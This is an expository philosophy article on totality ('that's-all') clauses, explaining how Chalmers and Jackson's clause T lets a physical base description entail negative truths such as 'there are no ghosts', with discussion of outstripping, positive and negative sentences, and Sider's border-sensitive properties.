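# The "That's-All" Clause: Totality Facts and Negative Truths in Descriptions of the World

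## Why a complete list of facts leaves negative truths open

In philosophy, a "that's-all" clause, or totality clause, completes a description of the world by adding that nothing else exists. It is needed because a description can mention everything that exists and still leave open whether other things exist too. This gap affects any attempt to derive all truths from a few basic ones, and so it affects physicalism, the view that the world is at bottom physical. It also raises a puzzle about what in the world could make "there are no ghosts" true. Database designers face the same gap when they decide how to treat anything that isn't recorded. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson use the clause in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) to repair a claim about how much follows from physics.

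### Three objects and a fourth

Take a world that contains three objects, a, b and c, and nothing else. All three are red, and they lie in a row. Here is every positive fact about them, meaning, roughly, every fact about what there is and what it is like:

- a is red, b is red, and c is red.
- a lies to the left of b, b lies to the left of c, and a lies to the left of c.
- a, b and c are three different objects.

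Suppose that colour and position are the only features anything in this world has, so that the list omits nothing. A larger world could contain the same three objects, with the same colours and in the same places, and also a fourth object, d, which is blue and lies to the right of c. Every entry on the list is true there too, but "there are only three objects" and "every object is red" are both false.

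A list entails a sentence when the sentence is true in every world where the whole list is true. The whole list is true in the larger world, but both sentences are false there, so the list entails neither, even though both are true in the original small world. The list does entail "something is red" and "there are at least three objects". It doesn't entail "there are at most three objects", so it leaves open whether there are exactly three.

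Making the list longer does not help. Weights, temperatures and absences such as "a is not blue" could be added to the example, but these entries would all still be true if d existed, just as the old ones would, because d leaves a, b and c as they were. An entry like "a is the heaviest object" would exclude something, but only because it already contains a claim about everything there is. Denying the extra objects one at a time does not help either. "d does not exist" leaves open whether e exists, "e does not exist" leaves open whether f exists, and even denying every named candidate would leave open whether there are objects that nobody has named.

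Whatever follows from a description is true in every world where the description is true. So if the description is also true in some larger world, a sentence that is false in that larger world cannot follow from it. The argument does not depend on colours or on the number three, and it applies equally to an infinite list. Better reasoning from the same list would not help, because a premise is missing.

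The failure of the three-object list is an instance of a general pattern in logic. Logicians work with structures, which are sets of objects together with their properties and relations, and they distinguish existential sentences ("there is something that ...") from universal ones ("everything is such that ..."). An existential sentence that is true in a structure stays true in any larger structure containing it, because the object that made it true is still there. A true universal sentence stays true in any smaller structure, but adding objects can make it false. *Universal classes*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Colorado, also gives the converse, that any sentence that always stays true in smaller structures is logically equivalent to a universal one. Bertrand Russell argued from a gap of this kind that the world must contain general facts as well as particular ones.

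### Laplace's demon and the idea of a base

The three-object list is a simple version of a more ambitious idea. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows, at one moment, all the forces of nature and the position of every item in it. If this intellect could also analyse all the data, Laplace wrote, nothing would be uncertain for it, past or future. Philosophers call this intellect Laplace's demon.

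Chalmers (2012), in *Constructing the World*, keeps the outline of Laplace's idea but changes the details. For instance, if quantum mechanics is indeterministic, the facts about a single moment leave several futures open, so Chalmers gives the demon the distribution of matter throughout space and time instead. He retains the notion of a base description, a limited set of truths from which all other truths are supposed to be derivable. The set must be limited because the thesis would be trivial if the base already contained every truth. Chalmers measures its size by the number of families of expressions it uses, such as the vocabulary of physics or that of conscious experience. Fewer than ten or so families would be ideal, twenty would be acceptable, and more than a hundred would be hard to count as limited.

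A truth is scrutable from a base when ideal reasoning leads from the base to that truth. Chalmers distinguishes three versions of the relation:

- Inferential scrutability: anyone who knew the base would be in a position to know the truth in question.
- Conditional scrutability: a reasoner is in a position to know that *if* the base holds, then so does that truth.
- A priori scrutability: a reasoner can know this conditional without relying on experience.

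A negative truth gives one reason to move from the inferential version to the conditional one. Suppose our world contains no Laplacean demons. No demon in our world could know this, since its existence would make it false. But a demon in another world could consider our world from outside and ask what follows if certain base truths hold.

In Chalmers's *Glossary (for Constructing the World)*, a sentence is a priori if someone can know it with justification independent of experience. "If there is a red ball, there is a coloured ball" is a priori, but "If a glass contains H2O, it contains water" is not, because chemists had to discover what water is made of. Chalmers and Jackson point out, however, that the second conditional plausibly becomes a priori if we add the relevant empirical information to its "if" part, namely a full account of how H2O behaves, where it occurs and how it looks. A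 base description uses the same strategy, putting all the evidence in the "if" part so that the conclusion can be reached by reasoning alone.

Tom Donaldson (2014), in a review also titled *Constructing the World*, explains that "can" in "can know" ignores a thinker's contingent limitations. A sentence may therefore count as a priori even if its only proof is infinitely long and no mortal could survey it. If a truth doesn't follow from a base in this sense, even a thinker with unlimited time and intelligence couldn't derive it from that base.

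A scenario is a maximally specific way the world might be that nobody can rule out a priori. Scenarios include some ways the world might be that many philosophers would not count as possible worlds. For example, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two old names for the planet Venus, and on the usual view there is no possible world in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus. But it took astronomy to discover this, so there are scenarios in which the names refer to two different bodies. We can use scenarios as we used worlds in the three-object example, showing that a base leaves a sentence open by finding a scenario in which the base holds and the sentence is false.

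### What physics leaves open

Chalmers and Jackson ask whether ordinary truths, such as "water boils at 100 degrees Centigrade", follow a priori from P alone, where P is the conjunction of all microphysical truths. P describes the fundamental entities and properties in the language of a completed physics, and it includes the fundamental laws. They stipulate that P includes nothing fundamentally mental. Louis deRosset (2015) notes in *Review of David Chalmers's Constructing the World* that the P of the later book also explicitly includes macrophysical truths, which are about such things as the shape and velocity of large objects.

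P by itself is not enough, and two of the additions concern experience and location rather than absence. Many philosophers hold that no amount of reasoning from physics would reveal what it is like to see red. Chalmers and Jackson take no side on this and add Q, which specifies what it is like to be each conscious subject at each time, along with any basic laws that govern experience or connect it with physical states. The other addition, I, concerns location. Someone with a complete objective map of the universe might still not know which person on it they were, or what the date was. If the map showed two planets, one with oceans of H2O and one with oceans of a different liquid that looked the same, they could not tell which liquid they called "water". I therefore contains two truths of the form "I am A" and "now is B", which work like a "you are here" marker. The resulting base is PQI.

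PQI contains an enormous amount of information, but it has the same weakness as the list of three objects. Chalmers and Jackson make the point about P with angels and "epiphenomenal ectoplasm". Ectoplasm is the ghostly substance of spiritualist séances, and "epiphenomenal" means that it has no effects, so it would not move any particles or disturb any instruments. Every truth in P would be the same if the universe were full of it, so P does not imply that there is none.

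The laws in P do not change this. They are general statements, and some may well exclude physical additions, such as a particle that violates a conservation principle. P might even include a census of all the electrons. But that census would cover only electrons, and Chalmers and Jackson's examples fall outside the subject matter of physics. Q does not obviously help either. If we read it as a record of the experiences that occur, it could still be true in a scenario with an additional, ghostly subject whose experiences are not in the record.

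Chalmers illustrates how much information PQI contains with an imaginary machine, the cosmoscope. Its user can inspect matter and energy in any region at any scale, replicate any subject's experience in imagination, calculate what the laws would produce in hypothetical situations, and read off their own place and time. According to Donaldson, a reasonably intelligent user could find out who Jack the Ripper was. But deRosset notes that if ghosts are neither physical nor phenomenal, the machine gives no information about whether they exist. A user who searched for ghosts and found none would learn only that there are none among the things the cosmoscope displays.

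The scenario with ghosts agrees with every entry in PQI, so a user who rules it out needs the extra premise that PQI leaves nothing out. Simplicity gives the user some reason to believe this premise, particularly since Donaldson points out that a priori knowledge, as Chalmers defines it, need not be certain, but the premise is still an addition to PQI.

Chalmers and Jackson's remaining example is a biological generalisation. They say that P does not imply that all living beings contain DNA molecules, if that is indeed true. P contains enough to identify every organism made of matter and to check each one for DNA. But a living being made of some non-physical substance, with no DNA, would be a counterexample, and P does not exclude such a being any more than it excludes an angel.

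Universal claims and negative existentials (claims that nothing of a certain kind exists) pose the same problem, because each can be translated into the other. "All F are G" means that there is no F that is not G, so ∀x(Fx → Gx) is equivalent to ¬∃x(Fx ∧ ¬Gx). For example, "all living beings contain DNA" means that there are no living beings without DNA. Conversely, "there are no angels" is equivalent to "everything is something other than an angel". Deriving the generalisations of biology from a description of particular organisms therefore requires the same extra information as deriving the absence of angels.

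Some universal claims avoid this difficulty. "Everything red is coloured" is a priori, and nothing added to the world could be a counterexample, so it follows from any base. Other generalisations may be part of the base itself, as the laws of physics are part of P. The claims left open are those for which a counterexample is conceivable and the base would still be true if one existed.

Adding a separate statement for each absence, such as "there are no angels" or "there is no ectoplasm", would require the base to have a term for every conceivable absent thing, which a limited vocabulary was meant to avoid. Chalmers and Jackson therefore add a single general statement, T, that the world contains nothing beyond what the rest of the base requires. Everything that could be derived without T can still be derived with it, because scrutability, as Chalmers treats it, is monotonic. Whatever follows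 from a set of truths also follows from any larger set that contains it.

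## Positive and negative sentences

Only some truths need the added statement T. In the three-object world, "there are only three objects" needs it, but "something is red" does not, because adding objects would make only the first sentence false. Chalmers drew this distinction in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) to say which truths a physical description should be expected to settle. If a koala is eating in a gum tree in our world, an identical koala is doing the same in every physically identical world, whether or not that world also has angels. But the truth that our world has no living ectoplasm depends both on what the world contains and on its containing nothing more.

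### Outstripping

Chalmers and Jackson make "bigger" precise by defining when one world outstrips another. World W1 outstrips world W2 if some proper part of W1 is a qualitative duplicate of W2 and no proper part of W2 is a qualitative duplicate of W1. A proper part of a thing is any part other than the whole, and a qualitative duplicate of a thing is exactly like it in itself, whatever its surroundings. The four-object world outstrips the three-object world because a, b and c in the larger world together duplicate the smaller one. If one world contains only a red ball and another contains only a blue ball, neither outstrips the other.

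The condition that the reverse must not hold matters for infinite worlds. Suppose a world consists of an endless row of identical, evenly spaced balls, with a first ball but no last one. If we remove the first ball, the remaining row is exactly like the original. So this world contains a duplicate of itself as a proper part, and without the reverse condition it would outstrip itself. Chalmers omits the condition from his later glossary, where one world outstrips another when it contains an intrinsic duplicate of the other as a proper part. The two versions give the same results for worlds with finitely many parts. The 2001 version is better for infinite worlds, since nothing should count as larger than itself.

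### The three kinds of sentence

A sentence is positive if, whenever it is true in a world, it is also true in every world that outstrips that world. A sentence is negative if it is not positive, and anti-positive if its negation is positive. Informally, adding things to a world can never make a positive sentence false or an anti-positive sentence true. An anti-positive sentence that is true in a world is therefore also true in every world which that world outstrips.

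A sentence that cannot be false at all, such as "everything red is coloured", is both positive and anti-positive. Many others are neither.

These definitions range over all worlds, whereas *The Conscious Mind* defines a positive fact relative to one world, as one that holds in every world containing that world as a proper part. Chalmers keeps the relative version in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, where a positive truth is one that holds in all worlds that contain a duplicate of ours. The two approaches can give different results for a sentence such as "either there are no ghosts or there is a kangaroo". Our world has kangaroos, so no addition to it could make the sentence false, and the sentence is a positive truth about our world. But it is not a positive sentence, because it is also true in a world with neither ghosts nor kangaroos, where adding a ghost would make it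 false. Chalmers notes the same effect for the property of being childless-or-a-kangaroo, which a kangaroo could never lose through an addition but a childless wombat could.

The reverse condition also helps with Chalmers's assumption in the 1996 book that if one world is a proper part of another, some positive fact holds in the larger world but not in the smaller. The endless row of balls is a counterexample, because the row without its first ball is exactly like the whole row, and Chalmers does not let facts depend on which particular ball has a property. Under the 2001 definition the principle holds automatically. If W1 outstrips W2, then "there is a duplicate of W1" is true in W1 and in everything that outstrips it, but false in W2.

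### Why grammar is no guide

"Something is not red" is positive even though it contains a negation. If a blue ball makes it true, the ball will still exist and still not be red in any larger world. "All life contains DNA" is negative, despite having no negation, because adding one ectoplasmic organism without DNA would make it false.

Translating sentences into logical notation helps with these two, because the first turns out to be existential and the second universal. It does not help with "Something is childless", which also looks existential, although calling an animal childless means that nothing in existence is its child. Chalmers describes a world in which physical wombats sometimes produce baby wombats made of ectoplasm when they mate. A wombat that is childless in our world could have a duplicate there that is a parent. Chalmers therefore counts childlessness as a negative property,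 along with superlatives such as being the most fecund organism in existence.

The only reliable test is to try additions, first on the sentence and then on its negation:

| Sentence | Effect of additions | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| There are more than five particles | A further particle still leaves more than five | Positive |
| There are no ghosts | A ghost makes it false, and no addition can then make it true again | Anti-positive |
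| There are at most five particles | A sixth particle makes it false, and no addition can then make it true again | Anti-positive |
| There are exactly five particles | A sixth particle makes it false, but in a world with four, a fifth makes it true | Neither |

"The tallest person is male" is also neither positive nor anti-positive. It is true in a world whose only person is a man 180 centimetres tall. Adding a woman of 185 centimetres makes it false, so it isn't positive. Its negation is now true, but adding a man of 190 centimetres makes the negation false, so the sentence isn't anti-positive either. As deRosset notes, sentences with superlative descriptions typically behave this way, and he uses them to argue against Chalmers's account of what the completed base settles.

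"There are exactly five particles" is equivalent to the positive sentence "there are at least five" together with the anti-positive sentence "there are at most five". No such pair is equivalent to "the tallest person is male". Suppose a world contains one man, then a taller woman arrives, then an even taller man. If a positive sentence A and an anti-positive sentence B were together equivalent to "the tallest person is male", both would be true when there was one person and when there were three. A would still be true after the woman arrived, because adding things can't make a positive sentence false. B would have been true before the second man arrived, because removing things can't make an anti-positive sentence false. So both would be true in the world with two people, where the tallest person is a woman. "The tallest person is male" keeps switching between true and false if women and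 men continue to arrive alternately, each taller than the last.

### Absences at the edges of things

These tests rely on the assumption that objects keep their properties when more things are added to the world. Logicians build that assumption into their definition of a larger structure, but it fails for many ordinary words, including some for which the failure is much less obvious than it is for "childless".

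In *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, Theodore Sider (2001) considers House-minus, the part of his house that includes everything except one window. He argues that House-minus is not a house, because otherwise he would own thousands of houses rather than one. But if the window had never existed, House-minus, or something exactly like it, would have been a house. So whether a thing is a house depends on what it is attached to. Sider calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing with that property do not have it themselves. He thinks that being a rock, a table, a cat or a person is maximal.

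Maximal properties belong to a wider group that Sider calls border-sensitive. A property is border-sensitive if whether an object has it depends on what is just outside the object's borders. Sider's example is a solid gold cube with edges one metre long. The cube contains a spherical region of gold one metre across, but we would not call this region a sphere. A smaller cube-shaped portion in the middle of the block isn't a cube either, for the same reason.

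Border-sensitive words can make an existential sentence negative. The world with the gold cube outstrips a world that contains only a gold sphere, because the spherical gold inside the cube duplicates the sphere. "There is a sphere" is true in the sphere world and false in the cube world, while "something is spherical" is true in both. Counting sentences can be negative in the same way. "There are at least two rocks" is true of two rocks lying side by side, but it would be false if seamless stone filled the gap between them, because there would be only one rock.

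Sider analyses the property of being a rock into two components. Something is a rock* if it has what it takes, in itself, to be a rock. It is a rock if it is a rock* and is not a seamless part of any other rock*. In symbols, with "part" understood as seamless:

Rock(x) ↔ Rock\*(x) ∧ ¬∃y(Rock\*(y) ∧ y ≠ x ∧ x is part of y)

The second half is a negative existential, so anyone who lists the rocks in a landscape has already said that something is absent, namely more stone beyond each rock's edge. A list of rocks* would leave open whether the stone continues, and a clause like T would be needed to rule that out.

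This creates a problem for one of Chalmers's own examples. He gives being a kangaroo as a positive property, one that an individual keeps in every larger world. Suppose that a kangaroo has lost the tip of its tail, and that a larger world contains a duplicate of this animal with a tail tip attached. By Sider's reasoning, the duplicate is only most of a kangaroo, so it isn't a kangaroo itself. "There is a kangaroo" is still true in the larger world, because the complete animal is one. But "this is a kangaroo" is true of the original animal and false of its duplicate, so it may not be a positive sentence.

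One could object to Sider that House-minus is a house. David Lewis suggested, in a discussion of cats, that we may count many candidates as one when they overlap almost completely, since they are nearly identical. On this view there could be thousands of houses on Sider's land, which we sensibly count as one, and being a house would involve no hidden absence. Sider replies that even when he sets counting aside, House-minus still does not seem to be a house. He adds that a house with a large extension has a part that would be a house if it stood alone. That part may be much smaller than the whole, so near-identity cannot explain why we don't count it. The second reply seems stronger because it does not depend on intuitions about an object that nobody has a word for.

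Consciousness is a more contested case, and it matters because Q is a record of conscious experience. Trenton Merricks imagines Mary, who has lost her right index finger, and Martha, who still has hers but is otherwise an atom-for-atom duplicate of Mary. Mary is conscious, but Merricks denies that all of Martha except that finger is conscious, since there would then be thousands of conscious beings where Martha is. He takes consciousness to be an intrinsic property, one that does not depend on a thing's surroundings, and concludes that a thing's atoms do not fix all its intrinsic properties. *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (Sider 2003) argues instead that consciousness is border-sensitive, and that the part of Martha is not conscious only because it belongs to something slightly larger that has what consciousness requires. Merricks defends his argument against Sider in *Maximality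 and Consciousness*.

If Sider is right, a statement in Q that a particular subject is conscious contains a small absence claim, although Chalmers counts local phenomenal properties as positive. One could fix this by restating Q in terms of consciousness*, Sider's term for consciousness without the requirement about surroundings. The part of Martha has consciousness* just as Mary does.

### Causes that are absences

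Causal explanations often cite something that did not happen. Suppose a world contains one plant, which died because nobody watered it. Adding a gardener who watered the plant would make this explanation false, since it implies that nobody did. The larger world must still contain a duplicate of the smaller one, including the withered plant, so the plant would have to wither despite being watered. That may break the laws of nature, but the definition of outstripping does not require the larger world to obey the smaller world's laws.

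So "a plant died because nobody watered it" is not positive. It is not anti-positive either, because it is false in a world without plants, and adding a neglected plant can make it true. We could derive from a physical description that the plant's cells dried out and stopped working. To derive that the plant died because *nobody* watered it, we would also need to know that the description omits no gardener.

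Adding something to the world can also affect whether a "because" claim is true. Part of the explanation for the plant's death, plausibly, is that it would have lived if someone had watered it. If we add a bystander who never does anything but would have snatched away any watering can that came near, the plant still goes unwatered and dies, but it is no longer true that it would have lived if someone had tried to water it. Physicalists have a related difficulty with blockers, hypothetical non-physical things that would stop physical conditions from producing what they otherwise produce.

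Causal sentences that mention no absence may have the same problem, depending on what causation is. An example is "The match lit because Ann struck it." If causation consists in the process that led from the strike to the flame, any larger world contains a duplicate of that process, and the sentence stays true. If it consists in the fact that there would have been no flame without the strike, the sentence is false in a larger world where someone with a lighter was ready to light the match if Ann didn't. We can't sort causal sentences into positive and negative until we have chosen between such theories.

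### Parts and duplicates

All of this depends on the notions of a proper part and a duplicate. The definition of a positive sentence would be circular if we could explain these notions only by saying which sentences are positive.

"Proper part" causes little trouble if it is not limited to spatial parts. Chalmers's angels hover in a non-physical realm, but the physical universe must still count as part of their world. "Duplicate" is harder to define. The group a, b and c in the four-object world does not share every property of the three-object world, because only the smaller world has the property of being all there is. Duplicates must match in some properties without having to match in that one, but excluding it because it is negative would be circular.

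Chalmers and Jackson accept that some notion in this area must be left undefined, and they suggest several candidates, including outstripping itself and intrinsic property. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers leaves the containment of one world in another undefined because he thinks it is as clear as anything we might use to define it. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, since an undefined notion cannot have a circular definition. However, it means that hard cases, such as the sphere inside the cube, have to be settled by intuition.

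Lewis offered a more informative definition of "intrinsic". As Sider explains it, Lewis begins with the perfectly natural properties and relations, which are the most basic ones and the ones on which everything else depends. A physicalist would look for them in particle physics. Two things are duplicates if we can pair all their parts so that partners have the same perfectly natural properties, and the parts of each thing stand in the same perfectly natural relations to one another as their partners do. A property is intrinsic if duplicates can never differ in it. Being all there is therefore counts as extrinsic, since a duplicate of the whole three-object world can exist alongside a fourth object. The definition does not mention positive or negative sentences.

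Rae Langton and Lewis later proposed an account that assumes less about natural properties. They call a thing lonely if its world contains only it, its parts, and whatever exists necessarily, and accompanied otherwise. On their test, a property is intrinsic if both lonely and accompanied things can have it and both can lack it. An extra condition excludes disjunctive properties, such as being either lonely and red or accompanied and green. Sider objects that being a rock passes the test. There could be a lonely rock, a lonely thing that is not a rock, and accompanied things of both sorts. Being a rock also isn't disjunctive if natural properties are those that play a special role in ordinary thought, which is one conception Langton and Lewis allow.

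This mistake would also affect the definition of outstripping. If being a rock were intrinsic, a lone rock and a matching portion of a larger rock would not be duplicates, since only the first is a rock. The world with the larger rock would then not outstrip the world with the lone one, at least not by containing that portion. The test would therefore miss the additions that show that "this is a rock" tacitly depends on an absence. Lewis's earlier definition avoids the error, but it assumes that some properties really are more basic than all the others.

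Even the earlier definition contains a totality claim. Two things are duplicates only if *all* their parts match, so a duplicate of the three-object world must contain counterparts of a, b and c and no unmatched parts. We can understand this without knowing which sentences are positive, so the definition is not circular. But we must understand "and nothing else", applied to an object's parts, before we can define what it is for a sentence to remain true when things are added to the world.

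## How the that's-all clause is stated

Informally, T is the statement that our world contains everything the base implies and nothing else. As Chalmers and Jackson use the word, one statement implies another when the conditional from the first to the second is a priori. To derive "there are no angels", we need a version of T that is more exact and also true, and the most obvious candidates are false.

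### Why "PQI is complete" is false

One could simply add the sentence "PQI is complete". In logic, a set of sentences is complete if it settles every question, so that for each sentence either it or its negation follows from the set. PQI fails this test on each of the readings that deRosset mentions:

- Syntactic completeness requires PQI to contain every sentence or its negation. PQI contains neither "there are kangaroos" nor "there are no kangaroos", because it doesn't use the word "kangaroo".
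- Logical completeness requires every truth to follow by the rules of logic. Those rules don't connect the word "ghost" to the vocabulary of PQI, so neither "there are ghosts" nor its negation follows.
- Analytic completeness lets us use the meanings of words as well. But if a ghost is, roughly, a non-physical being, no definition leads from a description of particles and experiences to the absence of such beings.
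- Modal completeness requires PQI to necessitate every truth, so that no possible world could match ours in PQI and differ in some other way. A world like ours with ghosts added would be a counterexample, provided that such a world is possible.

The reading that matters most for scrutability, that PQI implies every truth, also fails. PQI is compatible with ghosts and with their absence, so whether or not ghosts exist, there is a truth about them that it doesn't imply. A reasoner can see this without evidence about the world, so "PQI implies every truth" is false a priori. Adding it to the base would produce a contradiction, from which both "there are ghosts" and "there are no ghosts" would follow.

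"Nothing exists except what PQI mentions" is no better, because PQI doesn't mention kangaroos by name and the clause shouldn't deny that they exist. The clause should be true if PQI accounts for everything there is, and false if there is anything PQI doesn't account for, even one ghost.

### The minimal-world version

In 2001, Chalmers and Jackson stated T in terms of outstripping. They call a world that satisfies P a P-world, and a P-world that outstrips no other P-world a minimal P-world. T is the statement that our world is a minimal P-world. By this definition, the four-object world is not minimal for the list of facts about a, b and c, because it outstrips the three-object world, where the list is also true.

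The argument about angels works in the same way. For any P-world that contains angels, there is a world exactly like it except that the angels are missing. This angel-free world also satisfies P, because P contains no information about angels. The world with angels contains a duplicate of the angel-free world as a proper part, but not vice versa, since no part of the angel-free world is an angel. The world with angels therefore outstrips another P-world, so it is not minimal. Thus P and T together imply that there are no angels.

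This works even if there are infinitely many angels. Removing one from an endless row of identical angels might leave a world exactly like the original, but removing all of them could not.

Chalmers and Jackson say only that minimal P-worlds plausibly contain no angels. The argument assumes that for every P-world with angels, there is another P-world with everything except the angels. This is hard to deny if the angels have no effect on matter.

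If "All living beings contain DNA" is true, it also follows from P and T together. P rules out physical counterexamples, and T rules out non-physical ones, just as it rules out angels.

T excludes only what the base does not require, and is not specifically about angels. If we added "there is an angel" to the base and adjusted T to match, every minimal world would contain an angel, but none would contain two. Some descriptions have no minimal world, so for them the clause can never be true.

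### The entailment version

In *Constructing the World*, as deRosset reports, Chalmers instead formulates T as the statement that PQI a priori entails all positive truths. The restriction to positive truths solves the problem with "PQI is complete". If there are ghosts, "there are ghosts" is a positive truth that PQI doesn't imply, so T is false. If there are no ghosts, PQI doesn't imply "there are no ghosts", but that truth isn't positive, so it doesn't count against T.

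To derive "there are no ghosts" from this version, let G stand for "there are ghosts".

1. G is a positive sentence. We know this a priori, because adding things to a world with ghosts cannot make it a world without them.
2. "If PQI, then G" is not a priori. There is a scenario in which PQI is true and there are no ghosts.
3. We can know a priori that "if PQI, then G" is not a priori. **This step needs an S5-like principle.**
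4. Suppose that PQI and T are both true. By T, PQI a priori entails every positive truth.
5. If G were true, it would be a positive truth (line 1), so "if PQI, then G" would be a priori (line 4).
6. But "if PQI, then G" is not a priori (line 3), so G is false.
7. Apart from the supposition in line 4, we have used only claims that we can know a priori. So "if PQTI, then there are no ghosts" is a priori.

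S5 is a system of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In S5, anything that is not necessary is necessarily not necessary. The corresponding principle here is that if a sentence is not a priori, then we can know a priori that it is not. Writing □ for "it is a priori that", the principle is:

¬□S → □¬□S

Without line 3, we could still use line 2 to conclude that if PQI and T are true, there are no ghosts. But we wouldn't have shown that this conditional is a priori, because our knowledge of line 2 might depend on experience.

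The principle is not obvious, since failing to find a proof is different from knowing that none exists. In the standard logic of "all" and "some", for example, a computer can eventually find a proof of every sentence that has one, but no program can correctly identify every sentence that has none. But Chalmers's reasoner is not a computer program and has no limits of time or intelligence. It could look for a scenario in which a sentence is false, and finding one would show that the sentence is not a priori. This is easy for ghosts, since we can describe a scenario in which PQI holds and there are no ghosts. As deRosset presents the argument, the reasoner needs only to recognise that "if PQI, then G" in particular is not a priori. The general principle is meant to guarantee that the reasoner can do the same for every other absence.

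Lines 4 to 6 use only T and the fact that PQI doesn't imply G, so T excludes ghosts without our assuming that PQI is true. In an empty world, for instance, PQI would be false but T would be true, because the only positive truths there would be trivial ones, such as "everything red is coloured", which follow from anything. According to PQI, the world contains at least certain things, and according to T, it contains at most those things. The minimal-world version of T includes both claims, since a world has to satisfy P to be a minimal P-world.

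### Are the two versions equivalent?

In his glossary, Chalmers defines a that's-all sentence in terms of minimal scenarios and gives the entailment version as an example. The two versions can differ in truth value if the base leaves alternatives open. Suppose the whole base is "there is an electron or there is a positron", and the world contains one electron and nothing else. This world is minimal, because removing the electron would make the base false. But the entailment version is false, because the base doesn't imply the positive truth "there is an electron".

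The reverse cannot happen. Suppose our world is not minimal, so that it outstrips a smaller world in which the base is also true. Then "there is a duplicate of our world" is a positive truth about our world that is false in the smaller one. The base therefore doesn't imply it, and the entailment version is false too. So the entailment version is stronger, at least if our language can express such a sentence. The two versions should agree for a base as detailed as PQI, because scenarios in which PQI is true agree about the particles and experiences it describes, and can differ only in what else they contain.

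The web page for the University of Glasgow's research project *The Logic of Totality* gives the general principle behind the entailment version. If a description p entails every positive truth, then "p, and p entails every positive truth" entails every truth. By this principle, PQI can be complete only for positive truths, while PQTI is complete for all truths. Whether PQTI settles every truth is disputed, because some truths are neither positive nor anti-positive.

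### Why T depends on its base

The meaning of "that's all" depends on which description it follows. *Total Logic* (2014) treats "that's it" as an operator attached to a description, and a similar notation is useful here. Let T(P) be the statement that our world contains nothing beyond what P requires, and T(PQ) the corresponding statement for P and Q together.

Suppose that physical truths do not imply truths about conscious experience, and that people do feel pain. Then "someone feels pain" is a positive truth that P doesn't imply, so the entailment version of T(P) is false. We can even derive from T(P) that nobody feels pain, by repeating the above derivation that excludes ghosts, with P as the base and "someone feels pain" as G.

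Adding Q to P and T(P) does not fix this, because the result is a contradiction if Q includes the truth that someone feels pain. When they add Q, Chalmers and Jackson therefore redefine T as the statement that our world is a minimal world satisfying PQ. They also point out that the original combination of P, T and I is false if Q is true and P does not imply Q.

If P implies Q, then T(P) and T(PQ) exclude the same things, so replacing T(P) with T(PQ) is harmless. This lets Chalmers and Jackson use T(PQ) without deciding whether experience is physical. T(P), by contrast, can be true only if P accounts for experience. Jackson defines physicalism using a closely related idea, that of a minimal physical duplicate of our world.

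The indexical truths in I also depend on T. Chalmers and Jackson require the A in "I am A" to be an identifying description, meaning that the rest of the base, including T, implies that exactly one individual fits it. "Exactly one" includes "at most one", which is anti-positive. If A described someone's body and experiences, and a ghostly realm contained an exact copy of both, the description would fit two subjects, and "I am A" would not identify which one the reader was. In the 2001 version, T applies to PQ and so excludes such copies, and I then gives the reader's location in the resulting world. In the later book, T applies to PQI as a whole.

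### Why minimality concerns scenarios

A world is minimal only relative to a range of alternatives, which could be either scenarios or metaphysically possible worlds. The choice makes no difference for ghosts, but it does in an example from Chalmers and Jackson. Some philosophers hold that God exists necessarily but that nobody can know a priori that God exists. On this view, every metaphysically possible world contains God, but some scenarios do not.

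Suppose that this view is correct and that P doesn't imply that God exists. If we compare our world only with other metaphysically possible worlds, it could be minimal even though it contains God, because no possible world has everything ours has except God. Every minimal P-world would then contain God, so P together with this version of T would guarantee that God exists. But even though T would be true, a reasoner couldn't derive "God exists" from P and T a priori, because that would require knowing that God exists necessarily. Nor could the reasoner derive "God does not exist".

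The result is different if we compare our world with scenarios instead. In some scenario P is true and God does not exist, and our world outstrips that scenario. T(P) is therefore false, so we have to add "God exists" to the base and restate T for the larger base. This is the right result, because any truth that nobody can derive from the base should be added to it.

Chalmers's glossary definition refers to scenarios for this purpose. The entailment version needs no adjustment, because it already requires PQI to entail positive truths *a priori*. If we replaced this with "PQI necessitates every positive truth", the problem would return. Everything necessitates a necessary truth, so PQI would necessitate "God exists" even though we couldn't derive it from PQI.

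In 2001, Chalmers and Jackson offered two ways to deal with the problem. We could give a precise account of epistemic possibility, as Chalmers later did with scenarios, or we could fall back on the informal description of T whenever such a case arises. The informal description gives the right answer here, because if P doesn't imply that God exists, a world with God contains something beyond what P implies.

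### What remains undefined

Both versions of T rely on outstripping. The minimal-world version uses it directly, while the entailment version uses it to define a positive sentence. Both must therefore leave some notion undefined, and Chalmers and Jackson allow this to be minimality, outstripping or containing a qualitative duplicate.

The choice matters when the addition is a new property rather than a new thing. Suppose experience is a non-physical property of brains, and imagine a physical copy of our world without experience. The brains in that copy are not duplicates of ours, because ours have a property they lack. So, at least if properties do not count as parts, our world doesn't contain a duplicate of the copy and doesn't outstrip it under the original definition. The minimal-world version of T(P) could then be true of our world, even though it contains experiences that P doesn't imply.

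Chalmers and Jackson suggest an alternative that helps with this case. One world outstrips another if all the intrinsic properties and relations in the second have corresponding instances in the first, but not vice versa. A world with experience then seems to outstrip a physical copy without it, since it has all the copy's physical properties and others as well.

However, this works only if "lacking experience" is not one of the intrinsic properties we compare. If it is, the brains in the copy have an intrinsic property that ours lack, and neither world outstrips the other. Limiting the comparison to positive properties would make the definition circular. Lewis's perfectly natural properties would avoid the circle, if experience is among them or depends on them. Either way, we have to start with some distinction between having a property and lacking one.

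### One negative sentence instead of many

T is a negative sentence, since adding a ghost to a world where T is true would make T false. If T were positive, PQI and T together could not imply that there are no ghosts, because both would remain true if we added ghosts to our world.

T is not self-defeating, even though it is a truth about the world that PQI doesn't imply. T requires PQI to imply only the positive truths, and T is not one of them. "PQI implies every truth" would be self-defeating, since PQI would have to imply that very sentence.

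T replaces endless separate denials with a single clause, but it doesn't contain a hidden list of answers. We can write it down without knowing which things are absent, or even having words for them. We then derive each absence using T and what PQI does and doesn't imply. T therefore differs from what Chalmers calls trivialising mechanisms, which he forbids. An example is encoding every truth in English as a single real number and adding only that number to the base. To choose the right number, we would need to know all the truths already.

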